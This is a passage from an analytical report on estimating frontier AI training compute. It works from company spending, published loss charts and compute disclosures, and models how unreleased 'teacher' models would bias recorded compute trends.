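The first subtraction leaves research compute, which covers everything a developer does to make models, from small experiments to final runs. The second removes the final runs of publicly known models. The remainder covers all the experiments and abandoned runs as well as any hidden teacher, so it is an upper limit on the teacher's cost. A company's total spending covers every site it uses, including those that an estimate from satellite images can miss.

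### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI, using totals from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, as reported by The Information and The New York Times. For 2024, the documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Since the $1 billion was only one year's share, Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled it. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion of research compute. Including the cost of serving users brings the total to $6.8 billion.

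Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025. It chose these dates because a model usually comes out some months after its developer pays for the training. For GPT-4.5, it used the cluster size and duration given in the previous section and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $392 million. The website Aigazine reports the value in Epoch AI's chart as $400 million.

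For the other models, Epoch AI estimated training compute and converted it to dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a later Epoch AI study, give the formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The fraction is the number of chip-hours. With a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, 40% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. The table applies this rate to Epoch AI's 10th-to-90th percentile ranges. The GPT-4.5 range combines the uncertainties in cluster size, duration and price, treating them as independent.

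| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | (estimated from the cluster) | $200 million to $750 million |
| GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | $14 million to $69 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | $1.4 million to $14 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video generator | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | $1.4 million to $140 million |
| Each reasoning model, such as o1 | 1% to 30% of its base model's compute | up to $21 million |
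| Each update of GPT-4o, such as its image generator | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute | up to $69 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate for all the final runs is about $480 million, or 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute. Most of that compute therefore went to something other than the final runs of released models. This holds even if every model cost as much as the highest figure in the table. The total, counting five reasoning models and three updates, would then be about $1.3 billion, or about a quarter of research compute.

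The $5 billion is also uncertain, because it includes OpenAI's projections for the last quarter of 2024 and the two-year schedule is a guess. A three-year schedule would raise research compute to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to 8%. If the $1 billion was all that OpenAI spent on research that year, the share would be 12%. Epoch AI considers the overall scale plausible because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and reportedly lost a lot of money.

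### What the remainder contains

Aigazine describes the remaining amount, about $4.5 billion, as basic research, experimental runs and unreleased models. Denain and Wu also count training unreleased models as research compute, along with generating synthetic data. If OpenAI trained a secret teacher in 2024 and used it to write training data for smaller models, the $4.5 billion includes both costs, and neither can be separated from the cost of the experiments.

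"Unreleased" also includes models that weren't secret teachers. OpenAI may have abandoned some because they were disappointing, and others may have been unfinished. A model that OpenAI trained in late 2024 and released in summer 2025 would also be in the remainder.

A second run as expensive as GPT-4.5's would take up only 9% of the remainder. Using a three-year schedule instead of a two-year one changes the remainder by $1 billion, more than twice the cost of such a run. OpenAI could therefore have secretly trained another model of that size without the accounts looking any different.

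The method would be more sensitive if outsiders knew how much developers normally spend on experiments. They could then check whether a particular developer's remainder was suspiciously large.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these figures with the estimated cost of final runs for models released one quarter after the spending.

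| Developer | Spending period | Research compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to December 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

All three companies spent less than half of the money on final runs, but the largest share was more than twice the smallest. If MiniMax's 22.6% were normal, OpenAI would have been expected to spend $1.13 billion on final runs in 2024, $650 million more than Epoch AI found. That difference would have paid for a hidden run 1.6 times as expensive as GPT-4.5's. If Z.ai's 12.3% were normal, the difference would be only $135 million. With about one year of data from each of three companies, nobody can say which share is closer to normal, or whether a normal share exists.

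The individual shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Denain and Wu had to guess the compute of the main Hailuo model, and their estimate of its cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without Hailuo's final runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, though this is too low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its disclosed spending covers rented compute but not the hardware it owns. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would roughly triple the estimated cost of that training.

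The shares could plausibly differ because a company behind the frontier can copy what has worked for others, and so should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu conclude that the evidence is too weak to tell whether it is right.

They also think it likely that all three companies released their largest models of 2025, or that any private models they sold were light modifications of released ones. This judgement covers models with customers, and the spending figures can't confirm it for a model used only inside the company.

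A teacher's training cost can also be in another company's accounts. Anthropic says MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If MiniMax trained on them, its teacher was Claude, and examining MiniMax's spending would not reveal what Anthropic paid to train Claude.

### From dollars to FLOP

To find out how large a run the remainder could hold, one can turn the cost formula round:

FLOP = dollars / price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

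With the same assumptions as before ($2 per hour, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation), a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's remainder of $4.5 billion could therefore have paid for a single run of at most 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if OpenAI had done no experiments.

The next table shows smaller shares of the remainder. The omission ratio compares each run with Grok 3, which was the largest known run in the spring of 2025, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column gives the number of H100 chips needed to finish each run in 100 days.

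| Share of remainder in one run | Cost | Training compute (FLOP) | Omission ratio | Chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $225 million | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 47,000 |
| 20% | $900 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 | 188,000 |
| 50% | $2.25 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 | 469,000 |

At 5% of the remainder, the hidden run is smaller than Grok 3's, so the record still has the right maximum. The hidden run would exceed Grok 3's only if it took more than about 11% of the remainder, or $490 million.

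The share is the most important unknown, since raising it from 5% to 50% multiplies the estimate by ten. Price and utilisation matter less. At $3 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, the estimate for a 20% share falls to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly below Grok 3's training compute. At $1.50 and 50% utilisation, it rises to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic could at most double any of these figures.

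The chip counts make the larger runs look unlikely. Completing the 50% run in 100 days would have taken more chips than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024, which was equivalent to 386,000 H100s. Spreading the run over nine months would still have occupied the equivalent of about 174,000 H100s. The 20% run is more plausible, but it would have needed nearly twice as many chips as the largest known site had in autumn 2024 to finish in 100 days, or more than six months on a site of that size. OpenAI could have afforded a hidden run with several times Grok 3's compute in 2024, but it probably had nowhere to train it.

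The price of $2 an hour may also be too low. At that price, $6.8 billion would rent about 388,000 H100s for the whole year. OpenAI is thought to have had roughly that many only at the end of the year. Its fleet had been growing, so the average was presumably smaller, which means the price per H100-equivalent was higher. A higher price would make all the runs in the table somewhat smaller.

The method can rule out a frontier-sized run at a company with a small budget. MiniMax's remainder was about $109 million, and the total is fairly complete because the company rents all its research compute. MiniMax used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections between chips, for which Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation, the remainder would buy 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at $1.50, 35% utilisation and 8-bit speed, it would buy only 1.4 ×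 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's compute.

These figures apply only to a single large run. Experiments often leave chips idle because jobs fail or researchers need time to fix them, so the same money buys fewer operations. Denain and Wu warn that final runs may therefore account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

### Capital spending and contracts

The calculations so far use the cost of compute for the period when the developer had access to it. Companies and journalists more often report capital spending, the money invested in new data centres, which is much weaker evidence of a training run.

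Suppose a company pays $10 billion in January for a data centre, of which $6 billion is for chips and the rest for land, buildings and power equipment. The chips start work in September. The company expects them to last five years, so it records $1.2 billion a year in depreciation, the part of their value used up in each period. Only $400 million of this falls in the first year. If half the chips serve customers, $200 million of chip depreciation is for research, one-fiftieth of the original $10 billion. Depreciation leaves out electricity and a cloud company's profit, so it can't be converted into compute at a rental price either, but it at least covers chips that were running.

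The spending may also appear in another company's accounts. In 2024, OpenAI owned little compute and rented from Microsoft, which also built data centres for its own products and other customers. Microsoft's capital spending would therefore have been a poor guide to what OpenAI could train.

Long-term contracts are even further removed from training. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. At $2 per H100-hour, this would buy 6.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute of Grok 4. But *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on the filing, notes that only about half of the money is due by the end of 2030. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the amount due within a year at $69.8 billion.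 Another $213.8 billion, most of it due later, depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, or is in contracts that can be terminated.

Accounting rules can also change what a recorded expense represents. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic used to buy mainly cloud services and recorded the cost as capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly and spreads those costs over time, so expenses from different years may not be comparable. Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, and it doesn't disclose how much of the capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use.

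### Anthropic's spending in 2026

Anthropic's running expenses are more useful. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research compute for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion.

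If two-thirds of the first-half expense was research compute, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on it in six months. At the rate used for OpenAI, that would buy 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The budget could pay for one run of that size or about forty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $140 million each. A run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $700 million, or 12% of the budget. The conversion is rougher than for OpenAI because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips, and newer ones may cost less per operation than an H100.

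Spending rose again in the third quarter, by 77% to $9.863 billion. But $5 billion of the total was for short-term compute, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost twice as much, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, the amount of compute rose by only about 32%. An estimate that used the same price for both quarters would greatly overstate the growth in what Anthropic could train.

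Two of the unreleased models on Anthropic's loss chart date from August and September, so the third-quarter expense of $9.9 billion presumably includes some of the cost of training them. Nobody could have identified the models from that total alone, and Kaplan published the chart a month after the company filed its accounts.

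## Testing outside estimates against developers' disclosures

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published more about their models than they usually do. Neither company gave a FLOP total for any particular model, but the disclosures are detailed enough to check some of what outsiders had inferred from test scores, clusters and spending.

### The unreleased models

OpenAI made the first disclosure, a loss chart that Pachocki published on 22 November. It gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, then the company's newest released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from the same month. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. He says OpenAI's models began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years when their loss reached around 0.76, and he expects new abilities that nobody can yet test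 at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. The unreleased model's loss is about halfway between these two levels.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses. The table lists the Claude models from June onwards, with the values that 机器之心 reports from his charts.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
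| Unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Both companies had unreleased models with lower losses than any model they sold. Ability scores are also available for Anthropic's models, and the November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. The September model was already ahead of Fable 5.2 on both loss and ability score about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. But the unreleased August model scored lower than Opus 5.5, which went on sale a month later.

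Leaving out the unreleased models makes Anthropic's progress look slower than it was. The loss fell by 0.013 in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, but it fell almost twice as much, by 0.025, in the same time from Fable 5 to the November model. A hidden teacher could distort the compute trend in a similar way, but these figures are losses, and a lower loss doesn't have to come from a larger run.

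The three unreleased Claude models may not come from three separate training runs. A developer can resume pretraining an existing model and test copies of it along the way, each with a lower loss than the last. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, thinks both companies probably do this. In a reply to backslashN, he guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, and that even the strongest unreleased model may be about the size of Fable but trained with better methods. The August model could be an early version of Fable 5.2, since their losses are so close, but there is no direct evidence for this.

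The charts also don't show that any of these models taught another. The November model probably came too late to teach Fable 5.2, which had to go through post-training and testing before its release on 9 November. The August and September models came early enough. If one of them supplied probabilities for Fable 5.2's pretraining, it was more likely the September model, because Busbridge and colleagues found that students usually end up with a higher loss than their teacher, and the August model's loss is slightly higher than Fable 5.2's. But either model could have written examples for post-training, which doesn't affect the pretraining loss.

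机器之心 reports that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov expects that model to be the first Claude model bigger than Fable. If he is right, Anthropic hadn't started its largest run when it published the chart, so none of the unreleased models on the chart can have come from that run.

### Most Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

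The closest thing to a compute figure in these disclosures is a statement Sam McCandlish made at about the same time as Kaplan's article. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many took much less. backslashN adds that, according to a later clarification, the figure includes post-training, which makes it much more informative than a limit on pretraining alone.

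Anthropic had already corrected outsiders in 2025, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the $14 million per 10²⁵ FLOP used earlier for OpenAI, $20 million to $50 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. Its 2026 models may well be much bigger, but most of them still haven't reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

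McCandlish's statement doesn't identify the exceptions. Anthropic released many models in 2026, including small ones such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so "most" could be true even if all the largest models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded that threshold, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks some Opus models were below it, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. The phrase about the frontier narrows the possibilities a little, because at least some of the models that set new records must have been below the threshold.

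It is also unclear whether the figure includes a teacher's compute. McCandlish was talking about the threshold in state law, so he may have counted compute as California does, which would exclude the teacher's training and probably its forward passes. Kaplan's article doesn't settle the question. He lists synthetic data and reinforcement learning among the things that still need large amounts of compute, separately from the total for a single run. McCandlish does count reinforcement learning, so the separate listing is only weak evidence that the total excludes running a teacher. A Claude model could therefore have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and have learned from a model that used far more.

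With those gaps in mind, one can compare the statement with the outside estimates. The calculation from cluster size gave a ceiling of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 100-day run in 16-bit arithmetic at New Carlisle, the Amazon site that Anthropic uses. That site could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. The ceiling was correct, but as an estimate for a typical Claude model it would have been at least sixteen times too high.

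The statement is also compatible with the spending estimate. Anthropic's spending on research compute in the first half of 2026 could have bought about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even ten models trained with the full 10²⁶ FLOP each would have used less than a quarter of that, which fits Epoch AI's finding that final runs take a minority of research compute. The statement also leaves more compute unexplained, so Anthropic could have used more for a hidden run.

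### How Nesov revised his estimate

Nesov had published an estimate of the compute behind the Opus 4 models, and he revised it within hours of McCandlish's statement. The estimate is a good test case because he gave his assumptions both times.

He first guessed that Anthropic had trained the original Opus 4 on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips for three months, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation. From that he worked out the most efficient size for the model. Under 6ND, a model with N active parameters and r training tokens per parameter takes

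C = 6 × N × rN = 6rN²

He took r to be 120, for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about an eighth of its parameters for each token. With 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this gives about 650 billion active parameters. After the statement he lowered both numbers, to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The training data fell from 78 trillion tokens to 27 trillion:

Before: 6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

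After: 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one. Halving the tokens per parameter reduces it by a factor of 2. The smaller model reduces it by a further factor of 2.1, because the formula squares the parameter count, N. A smaller model needs less arithmetic per token and, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, fewer tokens.

He changed the hardware assumptions to match, with half as many chips and 16-bit arithmetic:

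Before: (5 × 10⁴) × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After: (2.5 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

McCandlish disclosed nothing that supports any of these changes in particular. If Opus 4.x is among the models he meant, outsiders learned only that C is less than 10²⁶. Nesov could instead have kept 8-bit arithmetic and 120 tokens per parameter and cut the cluster to 12,500 chips, which gives the same compute and a model of about 330 billion parameters. His two new calculations agree, but that doesn't confirm them, because he chose the assumptions for both after seeing the limit.

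Before the disclosure, Nesov had a second check on the model's size, from Anthropic's prices. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a larger model costs more to serve and leaves less profit at a given price. He assumed that Anthropic served Opus 4.8 on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which do about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost about $1.23 an hour. With 650 billion active parameters and 60% utilisation, a million input tokens would cost

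(2 × 6.5 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶) / (1.3 × 10¹⁵ × 0.6 × 3,600) × $1.23 ≈ $0.57

Anthropic charges $5. After including the higher cost of output tokens, Nesov calculated an overall profit margin of 83% to 84%, in line with outside reports of more than 80%. This match looked like good support for the 650 billion figure.

The check was weaker than it looked because the cost depends on the number of parameters divided by the utilisation. The table repeats the calculation with the lower utilisations that Nesov considered after the disclosure.

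| Active parameters | Utilisation when serving | Cost per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 650 billion | 60% | $0.57 |
| 450 billion | 40% | $0.59 |
| 325 billion | 30% | $0.57 |

The largest model has twice as many active parameters as the smallest, and at a fixed number of tokens per parameter it would have taken four times the training compute. Yet the costs are almost identical. Outsiders don't know the utilisation, so they can't work out which row is right from a price and a profit margin. The cost of output tokens depends mainly on how fast the chips read memory, but outsiders have to guess an efficiency there too.

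If Nesov's reading of the statement is correct, his original estimate was at least three times too high. The accuracy of the new estimate is still unknown, because a true value of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fit McCandlish's words as well as 7 × 10²⁵ does.

The revision affects the estimates for bigger models most. Nesov had put Mythos 5, a larger Claude model, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be 2.6 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. He now estimates about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, which he groups with Mythos, and that is less than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. He also cut his estimate for Anthropic's delayed run from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷. These reductions have less support than the one for Opus, because McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions and the largest models are the most likely exceptions. The reductions mostly depend on assuming that Anthropic made the same technical choices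 for all its models. Still, Nesov's estimates no longer imply that Anthropic has already trained a model with more compute than the largest run on public record.

Nesov also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been distilled from Mythos 5 during a further round of pretraining. He offers this conjecture in passing, as one way to explain Opus 4.8 without assuming that Anthropic trained it for much longer than Opus 4.6. If it were true, Opus 4.8 could have taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP while its teacher took about 3 × 10²⁶, and McCandlish's statement would be accurate but leave out most of the compute involved. Mythos 5 wouldn't be a secret teacher, though, since Anthropic has published a price for it. A database could include it as soon as someone had a usable compute figure.

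### Why OpenAI's losses fell faster

According to the disclosures, OpenAI's losses started falling much faster in 2026, possibly because of a large increase in training compute. If so, the apparent lack of growth in training compute since Grok 4 would be misleading.

Two days after Pachocki's article, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published the main analysis of OpenAI's data on 13 models. Cotra and Denain got their figure of a sevenfold faster fall by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The ratio is uncertain because the second line depends on the few models OpenAI has released since then, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. The unreleased model is only about two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at the new rate of 0.156 a year, but the same gap would have taken about sixteen months at the old rate of 0.022.

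A rough calculation shows that more compute can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 have losses of 0.904 and 0.876. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o goes up to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its figure for GPT-4.5 is 2.1 × 10²⁶. Taking the top of GPT-4o's range, and crediting compute with the entire difference in loss, gives compute the most favourable treatment. A tenfold increase would then lower the loss by

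0.028 / log₁₀(2.1 × 10²⁶ / 5 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.045

From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by a further 0.115. At 0.045 per tenfold increase in compute, that would take about 360 times GPT-4.5's compute, or 7.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. All the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have needed about 21 months to perform that many operations, even if they did nothing else. If GPT-4.5 took only 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the low end of the range calculated from its cluster, each tenfold increase appears to lower the loss by more, and the requirement falls to about 10²⁸ FLOP. That is still more than the 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling for a 100-day run at the largest known site in June 2026.

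The calculation assumes that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount. Usually the gains shrink as the loss approaches the lowest value that the text allows, which would raise the compute required. The estimate could instead be too high if GPT-4.5's training data contained relatively little code, because its loss on OpenAI's code would then understate the benefit of its extra compute. The effect would have to be large to change the conclusion.

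Better methods or better data must therefore have contributed a lot. A tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4.5 would explain at most 0.045 of the 0.115 in the main calculation, or about 40%. According to 杨, Pachocki writes that AI systems have started to suggest ideas for pretraining algorithms, and he thinks that research could produce a rush of fundamental advances as early as 2027. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a personal comment by a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A larger share of code in the training data could matter just as much, since OpenAI measures the loss on code.

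A hidden teacher trained with older methods doesn't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761. If the model had reached that loss by copying a teacher's probabilities, the teacher would normally have needed an even lower loss, and so even more compute than the amount the calculation already rules out. The teacher could have been trained with better methods, but those methods would then explain most of the improvement. This argument doesn't apply to a teacher that mainly wrote or selected training text, because reinforcement learning might have made it good at that without lowering its own loss.

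Compute and methods are also hard to separate completely because, as Davidson stresses, a method's benefit can depend on the size of the run. To estimate how much each contributed, outsiders would need losses from several runs of different sizes that used the same methods, and neither company has published such losses.

### The case for a threshold of 10²⁵

Because of the progress in methods, Anthropic recommends that laws for large developers use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kaplan argues that total training compute has become a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. He thinks developers may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, in which case laws that apply only above that level could miss some of the most capable models.

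Nesov's revised estimate for Opus 4.x, 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below the current threshold and well above the proposed one. He also estimates that the methods introduced in 2026 reach the same capability with about a third of the compute. A model as capable as Fable 5, which he supposes took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would then need only 10²⁶, the current threshold.

By the same reasoning, the lower threshold would also eventually stop working. Two more threefold improvements would reduce the compute needed to train a model as capable as Fable 5 to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kaplan's broader proposal relies less on compute. He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, such as the ECI and tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. He would also measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

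Lowering the threshold would do little about hidden teachers, because a teacher trained with more compute than Grok 4 is already far above 10²⁶ FLOP. Another commitment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, could help more. 机器之心 reports that both will admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, to test powerful models before release. These evaluators might be able to find out how much compute an unreleased model took and which other models it had been used to train.

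## How much a missing teacher changes the trend

When a training run larger than any known one is missing from the data, estimates of frontier compute are too low, but the estimated growth rate is wrong only if the omission ratio changes over time.

### Errors in level and in growth

If the largest completed run always uses three times the compute of the largest known one, the true and recorded trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic scale. The recorded growth rate is right, but the record runs late. At Epoch AI's headline rate of 4.4-fold a year, compute takes this long to triple:

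log 3 / log 4.4 ≈ 0.74 years

The record is therefore about nine months behind.

If the omission ratio instead rises from 1 to 3 over two years, the recorded growth rate is wrong too. Recorded compute grows by a factor of 4.4² ≈ 19 and true compute by 19 × 3 ≈ 58, so true growth is √58, or about 7.6-fold a year. The recorded rate is too high if the ratio falls from 3 to 1, for instance because developers start releasing their teachers. True growth would then be 4.4/√3 ≈ 2.5-fold a year, and the rest of the recorded growth would come from the record covering a larger share of true compute.

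An error in the growth rate matters more in long-range forecasts because it compounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extrapolates fivefold annual growth to 2030 and projects models trained with roughly 3,000 times today's compute (about 5⁵). A constant omission ratio, however large, doesn't change that multiple. Growth of 7.6-fold a year would raise it to about 25,000, but the omission ratio would have to keep rising for all five years, to about 16. Even without any missing runs, Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold annual growth gives multiples from about 1,000 to 7,800.

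### The effect of release delays

The omission ratio can be well above 1 even if no developer keeps a model secret, because a model enters the record only after its release. Epoch AI allows one quarter for this delay in its spending comparisons. If the frontier grows 4.4-fold a year, a three-month delay alone hides growth of about 1.4-fold, and a six-month delay hides about 2.1-fold.

A delay lowers the recorded growth rate only if it is getting longer. If it grows from three months to nine over two years, the models released in those two years represent only a year and a half of training progress. Recorded growth then falls from 4.4-fold a year to about 3-fold (4.4^(1.5/2)), even though developers are scaling up as fast as before.

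Epoch AI also needs time to add new models to its database. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) left 2024 data out of its forecast fit because the database ran a few months behind releases. Both delays affect a trend that runs to the present.

### Why a long fit hides the problem

Changing the last few points barely moves a line fitted to many years of data. If the points are evenly spaced, a short calculation shows how much it moves.

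The slope of a least-squares line is the sum of (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) divided by the sum of (t − t̄)². Here t is a model's date, y is the base-10 logarithm of its compute, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. If n points are spread over T years, raising the last fraction f of them by d changes the slope by d times the sum of (t − t̄) over the raised points, divided by the same denominator.

There are fn raised points, and on average they lie T(1 − f)/2 years after the middle of the period. The denominator is about nT²/12, because evenly spread dates have a variance of T²/12. The change in slope is therefore

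d × fn × T(1 − f)/2 ÷ (nT²/12) = 6 × d × f × (1 − f) / T

If the recorded compute values for the last two of 14 years are too low by a factor of 3, then d = log₁₀3 ≈ 0.477 and f = 1/7. Correcting them raises the slope by 0.025, so growth is 4.4 × 10^0.025, or about 4.7-fold a year. The table applies the same factor to shorter fits, each with a recorded growth rate of 4.4-fold a year.

| Length of fit | Period in which the points are too low | Corrected growth per year |
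|---|---|---|
| 14 years | Last 2 years | 4.7× |
| 6 years | Last 2 years | 5.6× |
| 4 years | Last 2 years | 6.6× |
| 2 years | Last year | 10× |
| 2 years | Both years | 4.4× |

Correcting for a missing teacher makes no noticeable difference to Epoch AI's 14-year fit to 428 models, which has a 90% interval of 4.3-fold to 5.2-fold growth a year and accounts for only 60% of the variation in the data. In a two-year fit, the same error in one year more than doubles the estimated growth rate. If the error affects both years equally, the estimated growth rate is correct and only the compute level is too low.

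The 10-fold figure is higher than the earlier 7.6-fold figure, even though the omission ratio ends at 3 in both cases, because a sudden jump in the middle raises the whole second half of the data. This makes a fitted line steeper than a gradual rise does. Anyone fitting a trend over a short period should also compare the values at the start and end of that period.

The formula assumes that every recent point is too low by the same factor, but one missing teacher has less effect on a fit that includes several models at each date. In a six-year fit to the top five language models, where recorded growth is fivefold, raising all the points from the last two years by a factor of 3 gives 6.4-fold growth. Raising only one in five of those points by the same factor gives about 5.25-fold growth, which is well inside Epoch AI's interval.

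Unreleased models have already changed one short trend, though in ability rather than compute. METR, the independent evaluator, fitted lines to the AECI scores of Anthropic's models. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, the scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 since then, or 1.9 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's own earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that the newer internal models raised it. He adds that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

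### Random errors, omissions and overestimates

Epoch AI assumes that its compute estimates are not too high or too low on average. If so, random errors partly cancel when estimates are averaged. If 25 independent estimates each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth, as the label "Confident" implies, averaging them on a logarithmic scale divides the error by √25 = 5. The average then has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3^(1/5) ≈ 1.25.

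Omissions don't cancel out, because each one can only make the recorded frontier too low. If missing runs make all 25 points too low by a factor of 3, the average is also too low by a factor of 3, and adding more points with the same fault won't correct it. Some estimation errors don't cancel out either. If Epoch AI assumes the same utilisation for many models and the assumption is wrong, all those estimates are wrong in the same direction.

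A running maximum uses only the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. If five models had used equal amounts of compute, and their estimates had random errors of the size just described, the highest estimate would typically be about 2.2 times the true value. A recorded maximum can therefore be too high even if every estimate is unbiased.

A hidden teacher can also cause an overestimate. If Epoch AI infers a well-taught student's compute from its benchmark scores, the student's entry will be too high, while the teacher will still be missing from the record.

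Omissions and overestimates can be combined in one correction:

correction = omission ratio / overestimation factor

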